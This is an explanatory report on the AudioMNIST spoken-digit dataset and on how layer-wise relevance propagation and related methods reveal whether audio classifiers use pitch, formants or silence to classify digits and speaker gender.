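# AudioMNIST: a spoken-digit dataset and what relevance maps show about audio classifiers

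## What is AudioMNIST, and how does layer-wise relevance propagation explain a classifier?

AudioMNIST is a public dataset of 30,000 short recordings of people saying the English digits from zero to nine. Sören Becker and four colleagues, from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin and partner institutions, released it in 2018 with a study of neural networks that classify sound. A neural network is a program with many adjustable weights, which are tuned on labelled examples so that its outputs match the labels. The trained network may classify new recordings almost without error, even though nobody knows which part of the sound it uses. Reading the weights doesn't help much, because there can be millions of them and one weight rarely means anything by itself.

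Accuracy can also mislead. If all the women in a dataset were recorded in one room and all the men in another, a network trained to tell women from men could learn the echo of each room, score perfectly on that dataset, and fail on recordings from a third room. Becker and colleagues wanted a way to detect this kind of error in audio classifiers. They trained one network, adapted from the image-recognition network AlexNet, on spectrograms, which are pictures of the sound, and another, AudioNet, on the raw signal. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to trace each network's output back to its inputs, and altered recordings to test whether the networks relied on the features LRP had highlighted.

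The study has two main versions. The preprint, *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, appeared in 2018 and was revised in 2019. *AudioMNIST* (Becker, Vielhaben and colleagues, 2023) extended it with an experiment on human listeners, with Johanna Vielhaben as joint first author. The Journal of the Franklin Institute published this version in December 2023, in a volume dated 2024, so citations give either year. The preprint uses "gender" for the speaker attribute the networks classify and the journal version uses "sex", but both words refer to the same male and female labels. The dataset's files still use "gender", so this report uses "gender task" for both versions.

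### The recordings

AudioMNIST is named after MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s as a first test for image classifiers. MNIST is small, and anyone can check its labels by eye. AudioMNIST offers much the same for sound, with short recordings of ten words that listeners can identify without expertise.

Sixty people took part, 12 women and 48 men, aged 22 to 61. Each said every digit 50 times, for a total of 500 recordings per person. They spoke in quiet offices into a RØDE NT-USB microphone, recorded at 48,000 measurements per second (48 kHz), and all gave written consent. A metadata file describes the speakers. Ploujnikov's (2022) script for loading the dataset through the sharing site Hugging Face handles fields for age, gender, accent, origin, native-speaker status, and the date and room of the recording. The date and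 room would let someone check for the echo problem, but the script drops them on loading.

Most of the 60 speakers in AudioMNIST say the English digits with a German accent, although Ploujnikov's script has 14 accent labels, including Danish, Tamil and South Korean. *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise* (2025) describes a training set of 20,000 recordings with German accents only, which is 40 speakers at 500 recordings each. Most of the speakers are also male. Results on the dataset may therefore not carry over to other populations.

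The *AudioMNIST* repository of Becker, Vielhaben and colleagues contains one directory of audio per speaker, the metadata file, the two network architectures with their training settings (for Caffe, an older deep-learning framework), and scripts for preprocessing, training, testing and gathering more recordings. *AudioMNIST* is under the MIT licence, according to both MONSTER's data card for it and an adaptation on Hugging Face. The licence allows reuse, including commercial use, as long as copies keep the copyright notice.

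The dataset is usually described as containing about 9.5 hours of speech, and *DPN-GAN* (2025), a paper on speech synthesis, repeats that figure, but it is too high. It would make the 30,000 recordings 1.14 seconds long on average. The preprocessing script for the experiments fits every recording into one second and stops with an error if one is longer, so the total can be at most 8.3 hours. The real total must be lower still, because a spoken digit usually takes well under a second. MONSTER's version of the data is also consistent with a lower total, since each of its recordings has 47,998 measurements, or just under one second at 48 kHz. There is no known published explanation for the 9.5 hours. The figure may include the full recording sessions before they were cut into single digits, but that is a guess. None of the experiments depends on it.

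Digit recognition on AudioMNIST is nearly solved. *Lyric* (2026) compares nine small network designs on ordinary digital input, and three of them exceed 99% accuracy on speakers who were not in the training data. The smallest of those three has about 23,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. The smallest design overall, with 700 weights, reaches only 44%, so the task is not trivial. *Lyric*'s main experiment played the recordings from 15 centimetres away to an array of physical resonators, to test whether the hardware could do part of the computation before any digital processing.

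Much of the recent work uses AudioMNIST this way, as an easy first test for an unusual machine or algorithm. *Acoustic neural networks* (2025) uses the digits to explore networks that would compute with sound waves, and *Lead Zirconate Titanate Reservoir Computing for Classification of Written and Spoken Digits* (2026) uses 6,000 of them to test computing with a ceramic material. Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025) used AudioMNIST in *MONSTER*, a collection of large datasets for time-series classification. The median training set in that field's standard archive had 217 examples, so AudioMNIST's 30,000 long recordings suited the collection well.

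The dataset also still features in research on explanation. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) groups the work of Becker and colleagues with methods that explain a prediction by highlighting parts of the input. It criticizes most such methods for not showing what a network's hidden units encode. This fairly describes LRP's limits. A map can mark a region of the sound as important, but a person still needs a little knowledge of acoustics to work out what is in that region.

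### What is in a spoken digit

When a man says "three", a microphone measures the air pressure at regular intervals. Each measurement is a number called a sample, and the sequence of samples over time is the waveform. On a screen, the waveform starts with a weak, irregular ripple for the "th" and grows into a strong, regular pattern for the "ee".

The regularity comes from the vocal folds, which open and close at a steady rate while he holds the vowel. That rate is the fundamental frequency, and listeners perceive it as pitch. For this man it might be 120 times a second, or 120 hertz (Hz). For many women it is nearer 200 Hz, though the ranges overlap and anyone can speak higher or lower at will. The voice also contains harmonics, which are whole-number multiples of the fundamental frequency, in his case 240, 360, 480 Hz and so on. The "th" has no fundamental frequency or harmonics because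 the vocal folds are not vibrating and the sound is only air rushing past the tongue and teeth.

The throat and mouth then strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, depending on their shape. The strengthened bands are called formants. In an "ee", the lowest formant is around 300 Hz and the next is somewhere above 2,000 Hz. If the man says "four" at the same pitch, his harmonics don't move, but the second formant drops below 1,000 Hz, which is largely how listeners tell the two vowels apart. Formants also differ between speakers, since a shorter vocal tract raises them. A voice therefore contains at least two kinds of clue to the speaker's sex, the spacing of the harmonics and the position of the formants, and a classifier might use either.

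A spectrogram makes all this easier to see. To compute one, a program cuts the waveform into short overlapping stretches and measures the strength of each frequency in each stretch. This gives a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. The vowel of "three" appears as a stack of evenly spaced horizontal lines, the harmonics, which are brighter where a formant strengthens them. The "th" appears as a faint smear. The waveform contains the same information, but mixed together, because each sample is the sum of all the frequencies sounding at that moment.

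### Preparing the recordings and dividing the speakers

For both networks, the script first reduces each recording from 48,000 samples per second to 8,000. The reduced signal can represent frequencies only up to 4,000 Hz, half the sampling rate, which is about the range of an old telephone line. This keeps the fundamental frequency, many harmonics and the main vowel formants, but removes much of the hiss in "six" and "seven", so the relevance maps from these experiments can't show whether a network would have used the missing hiss.

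Next, the script creates a vector of 8,000 zeros, equal to one second of silence, and places the recording inside it at a random position. A "three" lasting 0.6 seconds has 4,800 samples after the reduction, so it can start anywhere in the first 3,200 places. This gives all inputs the same length, as the networks require, and prevents a network from using a word's start time to identify it. The script draws the position once and stores it, so a given recording is in the same place each time the network processes it. Because the exact zeros mark where the recording begins and ends, a network could in principle still use the length of the clip.

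Becker and colleagues split the data by speaker, so each person's recordings stay in one group. For the digit task, they divided the 60 speakers into five groups of 12. In each round, they used three groups (18,000 recordings) for training, one for validation, to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and one for the final test. They rotated the roles over five rounds so that each group was the test group once.

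AudioMNIST has recordings of 48 men and 12 women, so a gender classifier that always answered "male" would be right 80% of the time. To lower that figure to 50%, the gender task uses all 12 women but only 12 randomly chosen men. These 24 speakers are divided into four groups of six, each with three women and three men. In each of four rounds, the network is trained on two groups, validated on a third and tested on the fourth. Each network therefore learns the difference between male and female voices from only 12 people, and its 3,000 test recordings come from only six.

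No speaker may appear in both the training and test data, because one person's 50 repetitions of a digit sound much alike. A random 80/20 split of the recordings would put about 40 of a woman's 50 "threes" in the training set and the rest in the test set. The network could then do well by matching her test recordings to her training recordings. The problem would be worse in the gender task, where a network could memorise the label for each of 24 voices without learning how male and female voices differ in general. Its relevance maps would then show how it recognises those particular people.

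*Acoustic neural networks* and Dempster and colleagues also keep training and test speakers separate, but not all later work does. *Clustering of Acoustic Environments with Variational Autoencoders for Hearing Devices* (2025) drew 24,000 training recordings at random, and *An Exterior Method for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) averaged over five random splits. Random splits may be good enough for comparing methods within one paper, but they make the task easier, so the resulting accuracies are not comparable with those on unseen speakers.

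### How LRP divides up a decision

Lapuschkin, Müller and Samek, who co-wrote the AudioMNIST study, helped introduce LRP for image classifiers in 2015. The method takes a trained network and one input, such as the man's "three", and explains one output, such as the score for the digit 3.

The network first processes the recording as usual. Its units, or neurons, sit in layers, and each neuron adds up contributions from the layer below. A contribution is the value $x_i$ of a lower neuron times the weight $w_{ij}$ of the connection, so $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$. At the top, the last layer produces a score for each digit. LRP takes the score for 3 as the total relevance to share out and sets the relevance of the other outputs to zero. Then it works downwards. Each upper neuron $j$, holding relevance $R_j$, passes it to the neurons below in proportion to what they contributed:

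$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

A lower neuron usually feeds several upper ones, so it collects a share from each:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Repeating the two steps layer by layer carries the relevance back to the input. Each of the 8,000 samples in a waveform, or each cell in a spectrogram, gets a score. These scores form a relevance map when drawn over the input.

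For example, suppose two upper neurons, A and B, have relevance 8 and 2. Input 1 contributed 3 to each, while input 2 contributed 1 to A and −1 to B.

| | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Relevance from A | Relevance from B | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Input 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

A received a total of 4, three quarters of it from input 1, so A's relevance of 8 splits into 6 for input 1 and 2 for input 2. B received 3 from input 1 and −1 from input 2, for a total of 2. Their shares of that total are 3/2 and −1/2, so B's relevance of 2 splits into 3 for input 1 and −1 for input 2. Adding the relevance from A and B gives 9 for input 1 and 1 for input 2.

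The relevance adds up to 10 in both the upper and lower layers. This property is called conservation of relevance, and it follows from the first formula, where the fractions for each upper neuron add up to 1. It means that the scores in a map add up to the output they explain, so we can say that a region holds, for example, a third of the total. Networks often add a constant, the bias, to each neuron's sum, and if some relevance goes to the bias, the inputs receive a little less.

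Input 2 received a relevance score of −1 from B because it lowered B's value, and B counted in favour of the output. Input 2 also supported the output through A, which leaves it with a small positive total. When an input's final score is negative, LRP treats that part of the sound as evidence against the class. In a map for "female", a negative region is one that, according to LRP, lowered the network's score for "female".

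The basic formula is unstable when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If a neuron received 3 and −2.99, the denominator is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 splits into 300 and −299. The epsilon rule reduces this problem by adding a small number, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator. With 0.25 added, the shares shrink to about 11.5 and −11.5, but they add up to about 0.04 instead of 1, so the rule no longer conserves relevance exactly.

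The z-plus rule instead counts only positive contributions. In the worked example, all of B's relevance would then go to input 1, and the inputs would end with 8 and 2 instead of 9 and 1. The map changes even though the network and the total of 10 stay the same, so conservation alone is not enough to determine which map better describes the network. Researchers often use different rules in different layers, and the AudioMNIST paper does not name the rule used in each one. Anyone who rebuilds the maps from the paper's description has to choose the rules, and may get somewhat different results from the same network.

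## What does the spectrogram classifier use to tell male from female voices?

AlexNet is a 2012 network for recognising objects in photographs. Becker and colleagues changed it only slightly for sound. They fed it each spectrogram like a greyscale image, and trained one version to classify digits and another to classify the speaker's gender.

### A recording as a 227 by 227 image

The script computes the spectrogram from overlapping stretches of sound, each 455 samples long, or about 57 milliseconds. Each stretch shares 420 samples with the next. This gives 228 rows for frequency and 230 columns for time. The script drops the highest-frequency row and the last three columns to reach 227 by 227, the input size for this version of AlexNet. It also converts the strengths to decibels, a logarithmic scale, and subtracts the average spectrogram of the training set.

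The rows are 8,000/455, or about 17.6 Hz, apart. Men's fundamental frequencies typically lie between 85 and 155 Hz and women's between 165 and 255 Hz, according to *Voice analytics in the wild*. These ranges and the small gap between them cover about ten rows near the bottom of the grid, or 4% of the picture. Harmonics appear roughly every seven rows for a man speaking at 120 Hz and every 11 for a woman at 200 Hz. The grid is therefore fine enough to show the difference in pitch in the height of the lowest harmonic and the spacing between harmonics.

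AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by three fully connected layers, which combine what the filters detect. Becker and colleagues removed the normalization layers, reduced the input from three colour channels to one, and shrank the last three layers to 1,024, 1,024 and either ten or two units, but they added nothing specific to sound.

The network identified the digit correctly in 95.82% of test recordings, with a standard deviation of 1.49 percentage points across five rounds. On the gender task, its accuracy was 95.87%, with a standard deviation of 2.85 points across four rounds. Guessing would give 10% for digits and 50% for gender. The network made about 500 gender errors in 12,000 recordings over the four rounds. Each speaker accounts for 500 of the 3,000 test recordings in a round, so getting one speaker's gender wrong every time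 would lower that round's accuracy by 16.7 points. The standard deviation on the gender task is too small for this to have happened with any speaker.

### Where the relevance falls

Becker and colleagues show four relevance maps for AlexNet, all for recordings it classified correctly. Two are from the digit task, for a "zero" and a "one" spoken by the same woman. The relevance falls on different areas for the two words, but the researchers could not connect those areas to phonemes, the individual speech sounds such as the "z" and "r" in "zero".

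The other two maps are for the gender task, one for the same woman's "zero" and one for a man's. The woman's spectrogram is identical in both tasks, but its two maps differ, so LRP does not simply mark the loudest parts of a recording.

In both gender maps, most of the relevance lies at low frequencies. Becker and colleagues do not give a percentage or say where "low" ends. They hypothesized from these maps that the network relies on the fundamental frequency and the harmonics closest to it. That was already plausible, since pitch is a well-known difference between male and female voices, but four pictures can't establish it. To test it, they needed to change the pitch and see how the network's output changed.

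### Stretching the frequency axis

The researchers altered the test spectrograms directly, not the audio. For male speakers, they stretched the frequency axis by a factor of 1.5, which moves a fundamental at 120 Hz to 180 Hz and spreads the harmonics by the same factor. For female speakers, they compressed it by a factor of 0.66, which moves 200 Hz to 132 Hz. Without retraining, the network's accuracy fell from 95.87% to 20.3% (standard deviation 12.6 points).

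The 20.3% accuracy is well below the 50% expected from guessing on this balanced test set, so the network must still be separating the two groups while giving most recordings the wrong label. It tends to classify stretched male voices as female and compressed female voices as male. If the manipulation had merely damaged the spectrograms, or made them too strange for the network to handle, accuracy should have dropped to about 50%. That would have shown only that the manipulation destroyed something the network needed, without identifying what.

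An average accuracy of 20.3% means that the network got at least 59% of the men's recordings wrong, and at least 59% of the women's, because mislabelling only one sex could not bring accuracy below 50%. Compression leaves the top third of a woman's spectrogram without any original content, and the preprint does not explain how Becker and colleagues filled it. The network may have responded to those odd rows by answering "male", but that would not explain its errors on the men's recordings.

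About a fifth of the recordings kept their correct label. One likely reason is that a factor of 1.5 changes pitch only modestly. *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism* cites a ratio of about 1.81 between average female and male fundamental frequencies. Stretching raises a 95 Hz male voice to about 143 Hz, which is still an ordinary male pitch.

### Pitch or formants?

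A bigger problem with the test is that stretching the frequency axis shifts everything on it, including the formants, by the same factor as the fundamental frequency. Formants also differ between men and women. *Development of voice perception is dissociated across gender cues in school-age children* reports a formant difference of around 3.6 semitones, a factor of about 1.23. Stretching by 1.5 shifts the formants by seven semitones, nearly twice that difference.

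Formant frequencies rise as the vocal tract gets shorter, so we can express the shift as a vocal tract length. The first two rows below give averages from *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*, and the last two apply the factors of 1.5 and 0.66 to them.

| Voice | Fundamental frequency | Vocal tract length that fits the formants |
|---|---|---|
| Average man | 120 Hz | 18 cm |
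| Average woman | 200 Hz | 15 cm |
| Average man, stretched | 180 Hz | 12 cm |
| Average woman, compressed | 132 Hz | 23 cm |

After stretching, the man's pitch is still slightly below the average woman's, but his formants are well above hers. A network that used only formants could therefore have produced the same reversal, so the result fits the rival hypothesis about as well as it fits the hypothesis of Becker and colleagues.

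The classifier may use formant frequencies rather than pitch, and research on human listeners supports taking that possibility seriously. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* reports that the two cues together account for 98.8% of the perceived difference between male and female voices, so the dispute is over how much each contributes. In an older experiment, *Male and Female Voice Quality and Its Relationship to Vowel Formant Frequencies*, men and women spoke with an electrolarynx, which replaces the vibration of the vocal folds with a buzz at one fixed frequency. Although everyone then had the same pitch, listeners still identified the speaker's sex 88% of the time. The average formant frequencies closely tracked how male or female the voices sounded.

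Other experiments have varied both cues. In *The interaction of glottal-pulse rate and vocal-tract length*, Smith and Patterson (2005) used software called STRAIGHT to give five vowels from one man many combinations of pitch and apparent vocal tract length. Eight listeners labelled the speaker of each vowel as a man, woman, boy or girl. Within the normal human range, pitch and tract length had about equal influence. For vowels with a very low pitch and a very short tract, a combination not found in real speakers, tract length seemed to determine the label. In *Effects of frequency shifts on perceived naturalness and gender information in speech*, Assmann, Dembling and Nearey (2006) similarly altered whole sentences from two men and two women. Listeners rated sentences with mismatched pitch and formants near the middle of the scale from masculine to feminine.

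Some of the evidence from human listeners favours pitch. In *Resynthesis of Transmasculine Voices to Assess Gender Perception*, Groll, Dahl and colleagues (2022) used recordings of three transmasculine speakers from before and about a year after they started testosterone. The researchers swapped average pitch, pitch contour and formants between the two recordings, separately and together, and played the results to 20 listeners. Only average pitch had a statistically significant effect on perceived gender by itself. However, the study had only three speakers, and their formants may not have changed much. The review *Voice gender diversity* also identifies pitch as the strongest predictor of perceived gender, and describes the findings on formants as mixed.

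The length of the speech may explain part of the disagreement. In earlier studies that Groll and colleagues review, listeners often relied on pitch when they judged single vowels with conflicting cues, but listeners who heard sentences still perceived women as female after experimenters lowered the pitch to a male level. Spoken digits are between single vowels and sentences in length.

We can't infer from this which cue AlexNet learned, because a network may not weigh the cues as people do. At least one study has found networks that favour formants. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied models that translate spoken English into Spanish, French or Italian, where "I have become a student" requires a masculine or feminine form. They masked parts of the spectrogram to see which ones changed the model's choice. The most influential frequencies were between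 350 and 2,500 Hz, with peaks around the first two formants, rather than in the pitch range of 80 to 350 Hz. Pitch may still have contributed, since in 99.9% of the cases where masking changed their main model's choice, they had masked something in the pitch range. The formant region also contains harmonics, whose spacing carries pitch information.

The relevance maps are the best evidence that the AudioMNIST classifier uses pitch. The second formant in "zero" is mostly around or above 1,000 Hz, so a network that depended on it should show plenty of relevance at those frequencies, but Becker and colleagues found most of the relevance lower down. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) also reports high relevance at the fundamental frequency for other networks trained on these recordings. The first formant is harder to exclude. In "zero" it lies at roughly 300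 to 600 Hz, which is also where the third, fourth and fifth harmonics fall for a man whose voice has a pitch of 120 Hz. Relevance there could reflect the position of the harmonics, which depends on pitch, or their relative strength, which depends on the formant. Pitch is still more likely to be the main cue, but the stretching test adds little evidence for pitch over formants.

An experiment could separate the two by changing the sound before computing the spectrogram. STRAIGHT can do this, and so can the procedure in *No Pitch Left Behind* (2023), a paper on training speech recognisers with altered voices. To change only the pitch, its authors use an algorithm that alters the fundamental frequency without shifting the whole spectrum. To change only the formants, they first shift everything by a factor of 1.2 or 0.8, and then restore the original pitch and duration. Applied to men's recordings,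 with pitch raised by about 1.7 and formants by about 1.2, the two hypotheses predict different answers from the trained network:

| Change to a man's recording | Prediction if the network uses pitch | Prediction if it uses formants |
|---|---|---|
| Resynthesised, nothing shifted | Male | Male |
| Pitch raised | Female | Male |
| Formants raised | Male | Female |
| Both raised | Female | Female |

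The first row is a control, in case the resynthesis itself confuses the network. If the network uses both cues, the two middle rows should give mixed answers. The last row may also give mixed answers, because voices contain cues other than pitch and formants that a network might learn. Assmann and colleagues shifted both pitch and formants in sentences to values typical of the other sex, and found that the men's sentences still sounded more masculine than the women's.

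### A second AlexNet, and the limits of 24 voices

The classifier might also use the amount of silence that the script adds around each recording. Sarvaš (2021), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks in Speech Processing*, a bachelor's thesis at Brno University of Technology, repeated the gender task with his own AlexNet and his own implementation of LRP. His network reached 97.83% accuracy, and its relevance maps resembled the originals, with the most relevant cells mainly at low frequencies. But for male speakers, some of those cells lay in the added silence. On average, silence filled 75 of the 227 columns for men and 52 for women, so the women's recordings were about a tenth of a second longer. The network could use that difference without detecting anything about the voice. Sarvaš compares this to a Clever Hans predictor, a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons.

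He then set the most relevant 1% of cells to zero, and accuracy fell to 4.33%. When he zeroed randomly chosen cells instead, it stayed at 97.70%. He concludes that the network depends heavily on a small number of cells, but the test is hard to interpret. On his decibel scale, zero is the loudest possible value and silence is −80, so setting a cell to zero adds a tiny spot at full volume instead of removing sound. The comparison with random cells shows that the location of the spots matters, but not whether the network failed because it lost evidence or because it reacted to the spots.

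Sarvaš also tried a gentler change, replacing the top 1% of cells in the training spectrograms with the average of their neighbours and training the network further. Accuracy rose to 98.80%, and the most relevant cells were still at low frequencies.

The stretching test makes it unlikely that Becker and colleagues' network also relied mainly on silence. Changing the frequency axis doesn't change the length of each recording, so a network that relied on length should have kept most of its accuracy, but theirs reversed most of its answers. Length may still have had a smaller role, and might account for some of the recordings that the network still labelled correctly.

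The number of speakers limits all these results more than the number of recordings does. If pitch separated a network's 12 training speakers, the network could classify them without learning much else. Training on more people, including men with high voices and women with low ones, might make a network rely more on formants. The stretching result also varied considerably between test groups of six speakers, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. AudioMNIST could supply some of the missing variety, at least for men, because the gender task leaves out 36 of the 48 male speakers. Testing the network on their 18,000 recordings would show whether it mislabels the men with the highest voices.

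## What does the raw-waveform classifier use, and how does it differ from the spectrogram one?

AudioNet, Becker and colleagues' second network, receives only the 8,000 samples of the waveform. It has to extract any pitch or formants it uses, whereas AlexNet receives a spectrogram, which already contains the recording's frequencies.

### AudioNet's design and accuracy

AudioNet has six convolutional layers, which slide filters three values wide along their input. A pooling layer after each one keeps the larger of every two neighbouring values, which halves the length. Fully connected layers then turn the result into ten digit scores or two gender scores. The preprint describes nine layers with weights but lists only seven. The appendix of the 2023 version adds the missing two, both fully connected.

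The preprint gives the length of training as 50,000 epochs, or full passes through the training data, for digits and 10,000 for gender. The appendix also corrects this unit to optimization steps, each of which uses 100 recordings. Training on digits went through the 18,000 training recordings about 280 times.

A unit after the last pooling layer depends on 190 neighbouring samples, or about 24 milliseconds of sound. That is nearly three cycles of the vocal folds for a man speaking at 120 Hz and nearly five for a woman speaking at 200 Hz. The convolutional layers can therefore detect pitch, but they don't necessarily do so.

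AudioNet's accuracy was 92.53% on digits (standard deviation 2.04 points) and 91.74% on gender (8.60 points), three to four points below AlexNet on each task. Becker and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this gap, because they trained the two networks differently. AlexNet's initial learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, was ten times AudioNet's.

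AudioNet's lower accuracy than AlexNet on the gender task may come from one speaker. The researchers attribute AudioNet's large standard deviation to a speaker whose gender it got wrong fairly consistently. Getting that speaker wrong every time would lower accuracy in one of the four test groups by 16.7 points. If the groups were otherwise equal, the standard deviation would be about 8.3 points, close to the reported 8.60. Those 500 errors would also lower the average over all four groups by 4.2 points. Without them, AudioNet would have reached about 95.9%, the same as AlexNet.

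One speaker can't explain the gap on digits, since each accounts for only 1.7% of the test recordings in that task. But using the raw waveform doesn't seem to limit accuracy. In *FreqRISE*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) retrained the same architecture and reached 96.9% on digits and 98.6% on gender, above AlexNet on both. Different training or a different split of the speakers could explain the improvement.

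### Relevance for single samples

Becker and colleagues show AudioNet's relevance map for a recording of a man saying "zero", which the network correctly classified as male. The silence added before and after the word has no relevance. In a 50-millisecond close-up, the relevance falls mainly on high-amplitude samples, at the peaks and troughs of the wave.

Both patterns could come partly from LRP. The basic formula multiplies each input by a weight, so a sample of zero gets no relevance whatever the network does with it. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) also points this out. The blank margins therefore don't show that AudioNet ignores the silence or the length of the word. Similarly, if two samples have the same weights, the larger one gets more relevance.

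The map is also hard to interpret because every sample mixes many frequencies. We can't tell from a high score for sample 4,100 whether the network responded to pitch, a formant or background noise.

### Deleting samples

Becker and colleagues tested the maps by setting samples to zero and measuring how AudioNet's accuracy changed. They chose the samples in three ways: at random from the non-zero ones, by loudness (distance from zero), or by relevance. Deleting 1% of the signal had these effects on the digit task:

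| Samples set to zero | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.53% |
| 1%, random | 92% |
| 1%, loudest | 85% |
| 1%, most relevant | 77% |

The relevance scores contain information about what AudioNet relies on. But loudness alone, which can be measured without the network, produces about half of the drop.

Some of the damage may also come from the deletion itself. Setting a loud sample to zero leaves a sudden notch in the wave, which sounds like a click and adds energy at many frequencies. Random deletion mostly removes less of the signal and makes smaller clicks, because most of the samples it zeroes are quieter. The test can't separate the effect of the lost signal from the effect of the clicks.

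On the gender task, random deletion had no visible effect until about 60% of the signal had been removed. The preprint tentatively suggests that AudioNet relies mainly on the envelope, the overall shape of the signal. Random deletion leaves some samples in every part of the word, so the shape survives, whereas deleting the loudest or most relevant samples destroys it. The preprint leaves this for future work, and the 2023 version omits the explanation.

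The envelope is a more natural cue for digits than for gender. "Six" and "nine" rise and fall in loudness differently, but a man's "six" and a woman's "six" have much the same outline, apart from their length. Robustness to random deletion doesn't require an envelope cue, because pitch survives the deletion too. Zeroing random samples leaves a quieter copy of the original sound plus noise. When 60% of the samples are zeroed, the noise has about 1.5 times the power of the copy, but it is spread evenly up to 4,000 Hz, while most of the voice's power is in a few narrow harmonics. The harmonics still stand out, so a network that detects pitch could keep working.

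### Moving the relevance to frequencies

To choose between these explanations, we need to know which frequencies AudioNet relies on. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, which shares three authors with the 2023 version of the AudioMNIST study, introduces a method for finding this out, called DFT-LRP. It uses the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which rewrites a waveform as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The inverse transform adds these waves to recover the original samples.

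DFT-LRP inserts both transforms, written $T$ and $T^{-1}$, in front of the trained network $f$:

$$f(x) = f(T^{-1}(T(x)))$$

The second transform undoes the first, so the network receives the same samples as before, produces the same output and needs no retraining. The input now consists of frequencies between the two transforms, so LRP can continue through one more layer, the second transform, and stop at those frequencies. *CENDRe* (Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe, 2026) uses the same method to study networks that detect faults in machine bearings, and also notes that it leaves the model's output unchanged.

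This last step works like the earlier ones. Each sample $x_n$ is the sum of the values that the different waves have at that moment. Its relevance $R_n$ is divided among the waves in proportion to those values. If a sample of 5 consists of 4 from the fundamental frequency, 2 from a harmonic and −1 from noise, a relevance of 10 splits into 8, 4 and −2. Adding up the shares over all $N$ samples gives the relevance of frequency $k$:

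$$R_k = \sum_n \frac{w_{k,n}}{x_n} R_n, \qquad w_{k,n} = \frac{r_k}{\sqrt{N}} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{N} + \varphi_k\right)$$

Here $w_{k,n}$ is the value of wave $k$ at sample $n$, $r_k$ is the wave's strength, and $\varphi_k$ is its phase, which sets where in its cycle it starts. The paper prints the formula with a minus sign before the phase and without the $\sqrt{N}$, but the form used here follows from the paper's definition of the inverse transform. The total relevance stays the same because the waves' values at each sample add up to the signal's value there. In practice, the method adds a small constant to the denominator, as the epsilon rule does.

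A recording has 8,000 samples and lasts one second, so the frequencies are exactly 1 Hz apart. This is much finer than the 17.6 Hz rows of AlexNet's spectrograms, but a map by frequency alone doesn't show when each frequency mattered. A variant of the method applies the transform to short stretches, which recovers some of the timing but spaces the frequencies further apart.

### Which frequencies matter for gender

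Vielhaben and colleagues trained AudioNet's architecture on the waveforms again and reached 92% on the gender task. They also trained a second network with the same architecture on the strength of each frequency in the whole recording, without phase. It reached 98%, although its input contained no direct information about when anything happened. They then averaged the relevance over 3,000 test recordings, half from women, and listed the frequencies where it was above the 90th percentile:

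| Network trained on | Men's recordings | Women's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Waveforms | 99–156, 276–307 and 425–438 Hz | 182–255 and 392–487 Hz |
| Frequency strengths | 83–160 Hz, plus 24 frequencies between 293 and 436 Hz | 157–253 and 18–20 Hz |

For the waveform network, the lowest band for each sex matches the usual range of the fundamental frequency, and the higher bands fit its harmonics. For the women, half of 392–487 Hz is 196–244 Hz, well within their lowest band. For the men, half of 276–307 Hz is 138–154 Hz and a third of 425–438 Hz is 142–146 Hz, which suggests one or more men with fairly high voices. These averages probably describe only three men and three women, since 3,000 recordings is the size of one test group.

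This is better evidence for pitch than the waveform maps could provide, and in one respect better than the stretching test for AlexNet. The bands at 99–156 and 182–255 Hz lie below the formants, so the relevance there can't simply reflect where the formants are. But we can't tell from these bands whether the network also uses higher formants. Three of the four lists contain 100 to 104 frequencies each, which would be a tenth of about 1,000, so the researchers may have ranked only frequencies up to about 1,000 Hz, and the second formant is often higher than that.

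Another method, FreqRISE, gives a similar result. It removes random sets of frequencies thousands of times and records the network's output for the correct class each time. Frequencies score high if the output tends to be high when they are present. FreqRISE uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't share LRP's rules. For one woman's recording, Brüsch and colleagues found that FreqRISE gave most weight to the fundamental frequency, while LRP also marked the harmonics. In the time domain, LRP's relevance for the same recording was scattered. In an example from a man in the same group's *FLEXtime* (Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues, 2024), every method they compared marked the peak near 125 Hz.

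They also deleted frequencies instead of samples. Removing the 5% that FreqRISE ranked highest cut the average probability of the correct gender to 0.435, slightly below chance. *FLEXtime* warns that deleting frequencies can also introduce artefacts, so we can't attribute the whole drop to lost evidence. Still, this network seems to depend on a narrow part of the spectrum, which we wouldn't expect if it mainly followed the overall outline of the sound.

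The digit task needs more than pitch, because the same person can say all ten digits at the same pitch. Brüsch and colleagues expected the network to use formants and their order. When they deleted the top 10% of features defined by frequency alone, the average probability of the correct digit fell to 0.248. When they defined the features by both frequency and time, it fell to 0.139, close to the 0.1 expected from guessing. This fits their expectation, although the two kinds of deletion also damage the sound in different ways.

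### Two networks with different strategies

The network trained on waveforms and the one trained on frequency strengths both do well on the gender task, but their relevance scores by frequency had an average correlation of only 0.43. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the networks learned different strategies. The waveform network uses the fundamental frequency and one or two harmonics above it, while the other relies mostly on the fundamental frequency.

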